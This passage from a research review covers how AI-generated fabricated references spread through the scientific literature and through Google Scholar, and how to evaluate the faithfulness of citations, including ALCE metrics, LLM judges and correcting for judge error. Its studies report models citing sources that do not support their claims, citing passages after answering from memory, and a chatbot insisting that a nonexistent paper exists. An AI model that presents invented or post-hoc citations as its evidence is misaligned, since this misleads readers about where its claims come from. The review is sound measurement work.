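| *De Groene*, in Delta | Dutch universities | 0.07% (2023) | 0.5% (2026) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Computational linguistics | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and computer security | 0.89% (2020–2024) | 1.61% (2025) |

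The rates in different rows are not comparable because the audits count different faults. Xu and colleagues include real works with badly garbled titles and works they could not trace for any reason. Their rate was between 0.76% and 0.98% in every year from 2020 to 2024. One 2022 security paper, for example, cites "Heimdallr" in the proceedings of a 2021 conference, but those proceedings contain no such paper. At the earlier rate, more than half of the affected papers in 2025 would have appeared anyway, so blaming AI for all of them would overstate the increase by more than a factor of two.

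Software other than language models can also spread citation errors. Xu and colleagues found that 16 papers gave the same wrong title for a paper on a method called AugMix. They traced the wrong title to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers and their reviews.

In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter definition to computing-education papers published since 2021, counting a reference only if they could show that some of its details were made up. They found 30 such references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. The number of these references in papers at the field's main symposium rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

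More than half of the 30 combined a real title with invented authors. Zhao and colleagues matched references by title alone, so their method would accept all of these as real. They expect such cases to be few compared with their totals. Denny and colleagues searched specifically for mismatched authors, so the share they found may well be unusually high, but it suggests that the totals could leave out many AI-made references.

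The newest audit, from November 2026, is the corrected version of İlter's study of AI survey papers. The first version reported 17.0% of references as untraceable, but the corrected one found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%). This is below the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv as a whole, although the survey papers are newer. But 11 of the 13 were in two of the 50 papers, so one more such paper could have raised the rate considerably.

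Automated tools are not yet reliable enough to replace such checks. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references.

The rise may not have continued. A headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), from 28 November, suggests that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". None of these audits shows a decline, but Topaz and colleagues' data end in February 2026 and Denny and colleagues' in April. The number in print could fall without the models improving, if more publishers check references before publication. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of a 2026 computational-linguistics conference found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks.

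### How a false reference comes to look verified

Once a false reference is published, Google Scholar may create a record for it. The software extracts the references from each paper it indexes and tries to match them to works it already has on record. If it finds no match, it may add a record based on the reference and mark it "[CITATION]". Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains that such a record has a citation count but no abstract and usually no link to a text. These records are useful for real works that exist only in print.

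Suppose a chatbot invents another article by Varga and Lindqvist, "Napping and the ageing heart", and two authors cite it. Google Scholar may then list the article with two citations. A third author who checks whether it exists finds the record, cites the article and raises the count to three. Tay suspects that Google Scholar creates a record only after several papers have cited a work. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not appear to create such records.

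Tay examined a non-existent paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If those dates are right, the reference probably came from people, as the Van der Geer reference did. But Tay doubts the dates because the citing papers came from very poor sources. Tay also asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper. It searched the web and responded firmly that the paper existed, giving as proof the page of another article that had cited it. A paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake after finding a social-media post that exposed it.

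In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 72.6% of those who answered the question said they mostly took their references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button. Zhao and colleagues also used Google Scholar in their audit. They accepted a title if it showed that several papers had cited that title, so they would have counted Tay's example as real. Their method is most likely to miss the false references that have spread furthest. Even so, they found that records with no real publication behind them have become much more common since 2024.

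### What this means for later training text

Most of these references will probably stay in the literature. Topaz told 林 that 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted by the time of the audit. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) describes a November 2025 paper that, a year later, still cited a nonexistent *Nature* article credited to the site's cofounder.

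AI-made references are still far less common than human misquotations. The excess in PubMed Central is 0.27% of references, while Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9% of citations in medicine contain quotation errors. But the audits count only references to works that do not exist. Authors who accept an invented reference from a chatbot may also accept its misleading summary of a real paper, and nobody has counted those cases. A quotation-error rate measured in papers from 2025 would therefore mix human and AI errors in unknown proportions.

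Papers published before the end of 2022 largely avoid this problem, so they provide a cleaner human baseline. Some existing estimates already come from that period, such as the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, whose citations date from 2018 to 2020. An older sample compares current models with human writers from several years ago, but that seems acceptable because Baethge and Jergas found no clear change in the error rate between the 1980s and 2022.

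Whether AI-made references will affect new models is much less clear. Zhao and colleagues argue that models trained on open-access papers will learn today's invented references, and Xu and colleagues warn of the same effect, but neither team measured it. Tay doubts that such errors are common enough in training text to have much influence on what a model writes.

The evidence on memorisation supports Tay, at least for individual references. In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 began to recall real papers rather than compose plausible ones at about 90 citations. Even Tay's widely copied example had only 43, and most AI-made references probably appear in far fewer papers. Together, though, thousands of invented references that name real researchers might still strengthen the models' existing preference for prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues found that the real researchers named in invented references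 have on average 68.8% more publications than the authors in comparable real references.

Even without such repetition, a single page that cites a non-existent paper can mislead a chatbot that searches the web, as it did in Tay's test. The feedback may therefore reach users through web search well before it has any visible effect through training. Tay suggests testing for a training effect by checking whether models produce known ghost references more often than those references' frequency in the literature would predict. Tay knew of no study that had tried this.

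## Choosing a standard of faithful attribution

Before counting a model's citation errors, an evaluator must decide what makes a citation good. The evaluator can choose from at least five standards, but a bad citation can pass any one of them.

| Standard | What the evaluator asks | A bad citation that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Did anyone publish the cited work? | A real trial of naps and mood, cited for blood pressure |
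| Support | Does the work back the statement? | The one trial, out of several, that fits what the model already believed |
| Origin | Did the model's statement also come from that work? | A review that the model read and cited in place of the trial it summarises |
| Original source | Did the work report the finding first? | The right trial, with its result exaggerated |
| Human agreement | Do published authors cite the work here? | A misreading that most authors share |

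The existence of a cited source is the easiest standard to check, but it doesn't guarantee that the source supports the statement. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 130 research questions to 14 models working as deep research agents, which search the web many times and then write a cited report. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of the citations supported their statements. Every link from GPT-5.4 worked, but only 47.7% of its citations supported their statements.

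Some of that shortfall may come from the scoring rules. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and the judge marked uncertain cases as failures. But when Onweller and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, its support rate fell from 79% to 17%. Its scores for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%, so checking only links and topics would have missed the decline.

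### The "according to" test

The usual definition of support comes from the Attributable to Identified Sources framework in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement *s* made at time *t* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a typical reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*".

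For the nap trial, the test sentence is "According to Varga and Lindqvist, a daily afternoon nap lowers blood pressure in older adults". If the naps lowered blood pressure only in people who had high blood pressure, a careful reader would not agree with that sentence. The evaluator chooses how confident the reader must be, so the definition allows both strict and lenient grading.

A source can support a statement without using the same words. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that says of George Harrison's first solo album, "he was 25 years old". The evaluator first expands this into a standalone sentence that says who was 25 and when. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date then supports that sentence, although the reader has to calculate his age.

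Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude the quality of the source from their standard. An accurate summary of a badly run trial therefore meets it, as does an empty citation, which points to a second-hand report.

Support is also close to what researchers check when they measure quotation errors in human writing, so it is the best standard for comparing a model with people.

### Scoring a whole answer

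In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) measured support with two scores in a benchmark called ALCE. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences fully supported by their citations. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help support a sentence.

Let *C* be the set of passages that a sentence *s* cites, and let φ(*C*, *s*) be 1 if those passages together support the sentence and 0 if they do not. ALCE uses a language model trained to recognise when one text implies another to decide this. Then

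recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, and 0 otherwise

A citation *c* is irrelevant if it does not support the sentence alone and the other citations support it without *c*:

φ({*c*}, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1

precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*s*) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise

The answer's scores are the average recall of its sentences and the average precision of its citations.

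Suppose a model has three passages about naps. Passage A, the trial's abstract, reports that twelve weeks of daily naps lowered blood pressure in older adults with hypertension. Passage B, from the methods section, gives the length of each nap as 30 minutes. Passage C is about mattresses. The model writes three sentences:

| Sentence | Passages cited | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily naps lowered blood pressure in older adults with hypertension. | A, C | 1 | A: 1, C: 0 |
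| Participants napped for 30 minutes a day for twelve weeks. | A, B | 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| Napping lowered their blood pressure and their risk of stroke. | A | 0 | A: 0 |

Citation recall is 2/3, or 67%, and citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. Both citations in the second sentence count because the sentence needs both passages. The third sentence receives no credit, although passage A supports half of it.

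A system can also score well without being useful. Gao and colleagues found that copying the top search result and citing it gives almost perfect citation scores, so they also score the answer's correctness and fluency.

### What newer benchmarks count

Evaluators still use ALCE's formulas. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), for example, adapts them to sources that include more than text. Other benchmarks use the same metric names with different rules. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) uses GPT-4o to judge citation precision. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a benchmark of computer-science questions in which a citation counts towards precision even if it supports only part of a claim. The benchmark averages citation scores within each claim, then across claims. If partial support counts in full, the answer about naps has a precision of (1/2 + 1 + 1)/3, or 83%.

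Onweller and colleagues instead judge each pair of sentence and source separately. Under a strict reading of their rule, only the first citation of passage A passes, because no other passage supports its whole sentence. The same answer then scores 1/5, or 20%. Support rates from different benchmarks are therefore comparable only if the rules match.

Developers can also use these scores in training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, rewarded a model with 7 billion parameters for correct answers and for ALCE's citation recall and precision. The trained model outperformed, on average, the version of ChatGPT they compared it with. But a reward for support encourages the model to cite any passage that fits its sentence, whether or not the sentence came from that passage.

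### Answering first and citing afterwards

Suppose a model learned in training that naps lower blood pressure. It writes this claim, then searches its retrieved results for a passage that agrees and cites Varga and Lindqvist's trial. The trial may fully support the claim, but the claim did not come from it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this *post-rationalization*. They define a citation as faithful only if the source both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls attribution based on support "corroborative" and attribution based on origin "contributive".

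Readers may not need to care about the origin of an answer. In the opinion piece *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) urge developers to build models that cite their training data. They argue that a citation should support the answer even if it was not the reason for it. This seems right for a reader checking one statement, since a cited trial is equally good evidence either way. People also write sentences from general knowledge and look for a source later.

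The stronger argument for the origin standard is that a model searching for sources that agree with its answer may ignore the rest. If three trials tested naps and only one found a benefit, a model that already tends to say that naps help may cite that one. The citation passes a support check but misleads the reader about the evidence as a whole.

Citations added after an answer is written sometimes support it poorly. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer factual questions from memory, and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers were almost as correct as those ChatGPT wrote when given passages (38.3% against 40.4% on their measure), but citation recall was 26.7% rather than 73.6%. A better search would have found supporting passages for more of the sentences, making it harder to tell from the scores where the answers came from.

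### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it 1,444 real user questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They took a short phrase from the model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again.

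When a passage from a random document contained the phrase, the model cited that passage for it in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for passages the model had classed as relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. These figures cover only the 63–70% of cases in which the new answer repeated the phrase.

The experiment had no comparison without the added phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that comparison and repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead.

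The model gave the citation to passages it had retrieved but not cited in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Without the added words, the rate was zero. This comparison mattered most for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. The model had cited all of these before the change and cited 79–90% of them somewhere in its new answer, so the high rate is not evidence that the added words attracted citations.

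Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search the web and give correct answers. None was measurably better at citing, and one was slightly worse on one set of questions.

They concede that their results have another explanation. Once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model told to answer from the passages could cite the summary just to follow that instruction. A change in the citation also doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have used the Ledger article and then picked a citation without checking it against the source it used.

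### Changing the fact itself

A more direct test of origin is to change the fact in the documents and see whether the answer changes too. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with six models of up to 14 billion parameters. They chose a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. A model that gives the false number must have used the passages, while one that repeats the original relied on memory. For example, one model was given passages that dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but it still answered 1037 and cited two of those passages.

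Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory, depending on the model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate was lowest for the smallest model and highest for the largest (13.3%), but Llama-3.1-8B had a higher rate than any of them. The four larger models cited a passage for 89–100% of their answers from memory, about as often as for their other answers.

The rate depends on how the evaluator edits the passages. An early version of the test left the original year in some passage titles, which roughly doubled the rates. Implausible changes also raise them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the lower figure is the better estimate.

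Abbas and colleagues also report that standard support checks could not distinguish answers drawn from memory from those drawn from the passages. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result, because the edited passages in the experiment contradicted the answers from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 passages or sets of passages cited for answers from memory contained the number in the answer, compared with 96.5% for answers from the passages. A simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the checkers failed to detect whether the cited passages supported the answers.

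In ordinary use, the model's memory and the passage usually agree, and there may then be no clear answer to which one the model used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested facts without any documents, but it followed the edited passage in 191 of those cases, so knowing a fact is poor evidence that a model relied on memory. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a method that removes one source at a time and checks whether the answer or its citations change. This method can miss a source the model used, because removing one passage may change nothing if another contains the same fact.

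Looking inside a model can help explain why it cites sources. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed its tendency to cite. A match between a name in the question and in the document, such as "Uganda", mattered a great deal. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most important factors. By amplifying the parts of the model involved in citing, they restored over 90% of missing citations with little effect on the answers.

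This suggests that whether the model cites is determined partly separately from how it answers. But the evidence comes from one small model answering simple questions with one document each. None of these studies measured origin in a current frontier model. The substitution test requires only control over the documents, so an evaluator could run it on a commercial model too.

### The first report of a finding

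A model that learned about the nap trial from a review meets the origin standard by citing the review, but it meets the original-source standard only by citing the trial, which it may never have seen. A careful human author would read the trial or write "Varga and Lindqvist, as cited in" the review. An evaluator who wants to apply both standards should accept the "as cited in" form.

ALCE's formulas give no credit for citing the original source of a claim. Two of its three question sets use Wikipedia as the only source of passages, so a system can get a perfect citation score on them without citing any original research. This is harmless for many questions, and a review may even be the better source for a statement about what trials generally show. The original matters more for a particular result, because second-hand accounts may have distorted it.

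### Published reference lists as an answer key

Some benchmarks compare a model's references with those in a published paper, which avoids having to judge whether each source supports the claim it is cited for. *ReportBench* (2025) uses the reference lists of survey articles, and *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) compares the citations in an AI-written paper with those in the human paper it was meant to reconstruct. Precision is then the share of the model's references that are on the human list, and recall is the share of the human list that the model found.

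Suppose a published paper makes 18 citations, each to a different work, and three are wrong, about the human error rate of one in six. Two are to the wrong work, as when papers cite a 1978 chapter for the inverse efficiency score. The third is to the right work, but the paper exaggerates that work's result. One model reproduces all 18 statements and citations. Another replaces the two wrong sources with correct ones and tones down the exaggeration, but otherwise reproduces the same statements and citations.

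| Model | Match with the published list (precision and recall) | Citations that support their statements |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the paper | 18/18 = 100% | 15/18 = 83% |
| Corrects the three errors | 16/18 = 89% | 18/18 = 100% |

The answer key ranks the models in the wrong order. It penalises two of the corrections and ignores the third, because a reference list does not record what the authors said about each work. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* also counts missing and extra citations, so each replaced source would count as one missing citation and one extra. If the paper's bibliography file lacked the correct source, the benchmark would count that source as a hallucinated citation.

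With current systems, this effect is small compared with the other reasons lists differ. In ReportBench, OpenAI's Deep Research had a precision of 38.5% and a recall of 3.3%, while Google's Gemini Deep Research had 14.5% and 3.6%. Yet 78.9% and 72.9% of their cited statements, respectively, matched their sources. Human miscitation cannot explain most of the gap between precision and these match rates. Many of the unlisted works were probably reasonable to cite, even though they were missing from the survey's reference list.

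Human reference lists also contain works that have little to do with a paper's topic, such as software and general methods. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) reports that a language model judged 51% of human citations at least moderately relevant, compared with 86–88% of the papers chosen by the best automated systems. This gap does not show that the systems cite better, because they rank papers by relevance, while an author who uses software should cite it whatever the paper is about.

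The best defence of human reference lists is that they are still evidence of relevance. The people who compile them usually know the field, and even a misquoted paper is often on the right subject. Mobini and colleagues could usually tell these lists from lists of random papers in the same field. If a model misses most of a list, it has probably missed important work. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) sensibly adds that such errors should be interpreted in light of what the writer had to work with. For example, a model cannot cite a paper that its search never found.

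However, a source can be relevant to a claim without supporting it. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model write reports on the topics of 63 papers, using either the works those papers cited or works it retrieved itself. When the model could read 1,500 characters of each source, the sources supported 58% of its cited claims in both cases. When it could read only 400, support fell to 37% with the papers' sources and 45% with its own, although it covered more of the papers' reference lists in the first case.

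Chaganti reports support and recall of the human list separately, and also multiplies them into a single score. The separate figures are more useful, because the combined score reintroduces errors from the human list. Evaluators can use published lists to see whether a model has missed work that specialists consider relevant, but before counting an unlisted source as an error, they should check whether it supports the model's statement.

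## Labelling citations and correcting for the judge's mistakes

The *judge* that decides whether a source supports a statement can be a person or a language model. Models are far cheaper, but they make enough mistakes to change the measured error rate by several percentage points. An evaluator who relies mostly on a model therefore still needs a set of careful human labels to measure how often the model is wrong.

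### From a sentence to a label

An evaluator first draws random samples of citations from the AI system's text and from human text, using the same method for both. A collection chosen for convenience can't replace these samples. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,444 citations from library and information science in *Understanding before verifying*, but they started with the most heavily cited papers. Their collection is useful for testing a judge, but not for estimating the field's error rate.

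The evaluator then works out what each citation has to support. In the sentence "Napping is common in Spain and lowers blood pressure in older adults [4], which may explain the country's low rate of stroke [5]," source 4 has to support the claim about blood pressure and perhaps the one about Spain, but not the one about stroke. Under He and colleagues' rule, the evaluator keeps the clause or clauses just before the citation mark and leaves out the citing authors' own examples, comparisons and conclusions. If several claims remain, graders can grade each one separately and give the citation the lowest grade.

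Without such a rule, a judge may mark a citation down over claims the source was not cited for. *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2024) describes a sentence that cited a paper only for its data from South China. GPT-4 Turbo marked the citation down because the paper did not cover Greenland and Svalbard, which the sentence also mentioned.

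The judge also needs to read the source, and the abstract is not enough. If an article states that the people in the nap trial slept for 30 minutes a day, and only the methods section gives that figure, a judge with only the abstract has to guess. Yet automated checkers typically read only abstracts, according to *SemanticCite* (2025). In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of open biomedical questions, two model judges read the title and abstract of each paper that AI agents had cited. One judge found that 15.9% of the papers did not support the claim, and the other found 10.6%. *MagTrace* (2026), which tested AI systems on questions about magnetic materials, reports that many papers a model cited from memory had no abstract. Leaving those papers out would make citing from memory hard to compare with search, which mostly found papers with abstracts.

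Graders should not know whether a person or a model wrote the statement, because someone who expects chatbots to make things up may judge their citations more strictly. The evaluator can put all the citations in one format and mix the human and model ones together. Graders may still recognize the writer from the style, so it helps to ask them afterwards to guess who wrote each statement. The blinding worked if their guesses are no better than chance.

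At least two people should independently label a share of the citations that includes some from each group of texts. The evaluator calculates their agreement before they discuss the labels, and then they settle their differences, with a third person if necessary. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, by Maria Janina Sarol and colleagues (2024), shows how much work this can take. Five life-science students first labelled the citations of the same 10 articles and discussed their disagreements. They then worked on 20 more articles in changing pairs. Finally, they labelled the citations of 70 articles individually, and a second student checked every label.

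The students still agreed poorly on whether a citation was accurate. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose from 0.18 in the first round to 0.31 in the second. They agreed almost perfectly on which sentences of the citing paper to check (0.96), but not on which sentences of the source were relevant (0.37 in the second round). He and colleagues reported a much higher kappa, about 0.75, among three specialists who had revised their guidelines over several rounds of practice. The students had eight labels to choose from, seldom knew the specific topic, and often could not tell what a citation was for. All these figures measure agreement before discussion, so the final labels should be more reliable.

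### Nine types of error

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a detailed set of labels for citations. Its dataset, VeriCite, has 1,453 citations, each with a passage from the cited source. Of these, 504 are correct and 949 contain one of nine types of error. The examples below all misreport the same finding, that twelve weeks of daily 30-minute naps lowered blood pressure in older adults with hypertension. The last column gives the range of scores for the eight models that Liu and colleagues tested with reasoning switched on.

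| Type of error | Example | Number | Models' F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric error | Participants napped for 50 minutes a day. | 85 | 0.73–0.87 |
| Opposite | Daily naps raised blood pressure. | 92 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Tortured phrase | Daily naps lowered "blood strain". | 47 | 0.26–0.82 |
| Entity error | Naps lowered blood pressure in older adults with diabetes. | 116 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Over-generalization | Naps lower blood pressure in adults. | 74 | 0.28–0.53 |
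| Over-specific | Naps lowered blood pressure in older women with hypertension. | 61 | 0.17–0.52 |
| Partial evidence | Naps lowered blood pressure and the risk of stroke. | 25 | 0.19–0.43 |
| No evidence | Naps improve memory. | 431 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Other | Anything that fits no other type | 18 | 0.00–0.06 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either is low. *Precision* is the share of citations given a label that deserve it, and *recall* is the share of citations deserving the label that receive it. (ALCE uses these terms for other quantities.)

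To check the labels, two annotators independently graded 15 citations from one part of the dataset and reached a kappa of 0.763. On 49 citations from the other part, kappa was 0.634. Both are good by convention, but one more disagreement among the 15 would have lowered the first by about 0.08. In the second part, each annotator re-graded errors that the other had made on purpose, which are probably easier to classify than authors' accidental errors.

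The next table gives each model's macro-F1 as a percentage. Macro-F1 is the plain average of a model's F1 scores across labels. For the "right or wrong" columns, Liu and colleagues merged the nine types of error into one.

| Model | Ten labels, with reasoning | Ten labels, without | Right or wrong, with reasoning | Right or wrong, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 (397B) | 60 | 42 | 95 | 92 |
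| GPT-6.1-sol | 59 | – | 93 | – |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 58 | 42 | 96 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55 | 38 | 94 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 34 | 95 | 96 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 49 | 37 | 97 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47 | 49 | 92 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 47 | 35 | 93 | 90 |

Letting a model reason before it answered raised its score by an average of 13.0 points on the ten labels, but by only 1.4 points on judging right or wrong. Reasoning therefore helps mainly with naming the error. The gains were largest for over-generalization and over-specific claims, but these and partial evidence remained among the hardest types. Macro-F1 gives every label the same weight, so the 18 "other" errors, which the models almost never identified, lowered each model's score by five to seven points.

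Some mistakes came from leniency rather than misunderstanding. Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly calculated that a dataset had 278 more annotations than an earlier one, but accepted a citation that put the difference at 300, calling it "a reasonable approximation". Many human graders would accept it too. Qwen-3.6-Plus noticed that a citation had "device learning" instead of "machine learning" and dismissed it as a typo. An evaluator who wants such cases to count as errors has to tell the judge.

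### Why real errors are harder to find

VeriCite makes judging citations easier than it is in practice, so a judge that scores 95% on right or wrong may need more correction than that score implies. Each model received the relevant passage, so it didn't have to search for it. Annotators created most of the incorrect citations by distorting correct ones. In nearly half of the incorrect citations, the passage contains nothing to support the claim, which is the easiest error to spot.

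Sarol and colleagues collected real citation errors. They labelled 3,063 citations of 100 highly cited biomedical articles and found errors in 39.2%. That is more than twice the pooled human rate for medicine, partly because they counted citations whose purpose was unclear (13.6%) and empty citations (2.7%) as errors. Without those two, the rate is 23%. They also favoured articles that cite the same source several times, so neither figure is a general estimate.

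In February 2024 they tested GPT-4 on part of this collection, giving it five sentences from each source. It recognised 90% of the accurate citations, but its F1 on the inaccurate ones was only 0.09 because it missed nearly all of them. A smaller model they had trained for the task reached an F1 of 0.43. Its score rose only to 0.52 when they gave it the passages the students had chosen, so finding the right passage was not the only difficulty.

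Zhang and Abernethy tested related models on 250 citations in the same year and found the opposite bias. When GPT-4o had the title and abstract, it caught 92% of the unsupported citations but rated only 14% of the sound ones as fully supported. It marked down citations for small differences in wording that researchers usually accept. GPT-4 Turbo with excerpts of the full text had the highest overall accuracy, at 70%. Whether a model judge is too lenient or too strict seems to depend on the version, the instructions and the material it receives, so evaluators have to measure the bias of the judge they use.

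These tests used different models from VeriCite, so VeriCite's better scores might be due to newer models. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same 7-billion-parameter model trained and tested on two kinds of data. On SciFact, a set of single scientific claims paired with abstracts, the model's macro-F1 was 87%. On 222 real citations from Smith and Cumberledge's study of general science journals, it was 51%, and the F1 for contradicted claims fell from 83% to 24%. SciBERT, a much smaller and older model, scored slightly higher on the real citations, with a macro-F1 of 53%.

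Part of this drop comes from the labels. Huang and colleagues counted partly supported and unsupported citations as contradicted, although a source can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. They also had far fewer real citations to train on. Still, the untrained model made mistakes on SciFact. It answered "support" for 87% of the claims, often because the claim and the abstract shared a topic. It did so even for a claim about vitamin B12 and an abstract that never mentioned the vitamin.

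Newer models also have trouble with real citations. He et al. had nine language models sort 144 citations into accurate, minor error and major error. GPT-5-mini had the best automatic result, a macro-F1 of 0.69, and cost about one cent per citation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored above 90% in VeriCite when labelling citations as right or wrong, reached only 0.36. That gap is very large, even allowing for the harder three-label task and the noise in a test of 144 citations.

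The same experiments show that the full text helps only if the judge sees the right passages. Nine smaller classifiers had an average macro-F1 of 0.44 with the abstract alone, and did no better with full-text passages that a search program found using the original sentence. When He and colleagues first rewrote the sentence to contain only what the source had to support, the search found better passages and the average rose to 0.55, the same as with passages chosen by people.

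### Correcting the error rate

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. *Sensitivity* is the share of wrong citations that the judge calls wrong, and *specificity* is the share of sound citations that it calls sound. The evaluator estimates both by running the judge on citations that people have already labelled. The observed error rate then contains the wrong citations that the judge caught and the sound ones that it wrongly flagged:

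observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 20% of a model's citations, and its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity 0.90. Then

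true rate = (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 14%

In a sample of 1,000 citations, about 143 are wrong, and the judge flags 114 of them. It also flags 86 of the 857 correct ones, for a total of 200. The false alarms outnumber the 29 missed errors because the sample has far more correct citations than wrong ones. With this judge, the observed error rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above.

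*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to the share of correct answers, which swaps the meanings of sensitivity and specificity. It also shows how to calculate a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the judge's own error rates. In the example, the raw figure of 20% has a margin of about 2.5 points either way, but that margin doesn't account for the bias from the judge's mistakes. If the evaluator estimated sensitivity from 100 wrong citations and specificity from 100 sound ones, the corrected 14% has a margin of about 8 points. With 50 wrong and 150 sound citations, the margin is about 7 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the false alarm rate.

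The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags wrong and sound citations equally often. Badalova and Mayr's tests of five tools for finding faulty references show how low J can be. RefChecker, the most sensitive, has a J of 0.46. Hallucinator caught fewer faulty references (29 of 33) but accepted more sound ones (43 of 71), so its J is slightly higher, at 0.48. HalRef flagged 73% of the faulty references and 75% of the sound ones, so its J is about zero and no formula could recover the true rate from its output. This may be because HalRef is built for papers in one particular conference format.

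False alarms matter most when errors are rare, and non-existent references are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of items break a rule and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. About half of the flagged items are false alarms, even though the judge is almost always right. The paper also recommends drawing the labelled sample the same way as the main one. If the judge is tested on easy cases, it will look more accurate than it is, and the correction will be too small.

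A judge with low sensitivity can miss so many errors that a count of zero gives almost no information about the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure in conversations with AI agents, and that flagged nothing in one set of conversations. The paper also warns against mixing units. An evaluator who measures sensitivity per paper, counting a paper as caught when the judge flags any of its errors, cannot use that figure to correct an error rate per citation.

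### Separate corrections for human and AI text

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on two groups of texts, its mistakes shrink the difference between them but do not reverse it. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) derives this for a problem in drug discovery. The false alarms cancel when one observed rate is subtracted from the other, which leaves

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

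With a J of 0.70, a true difference of 10 points between human and AI citations would appear as 7.

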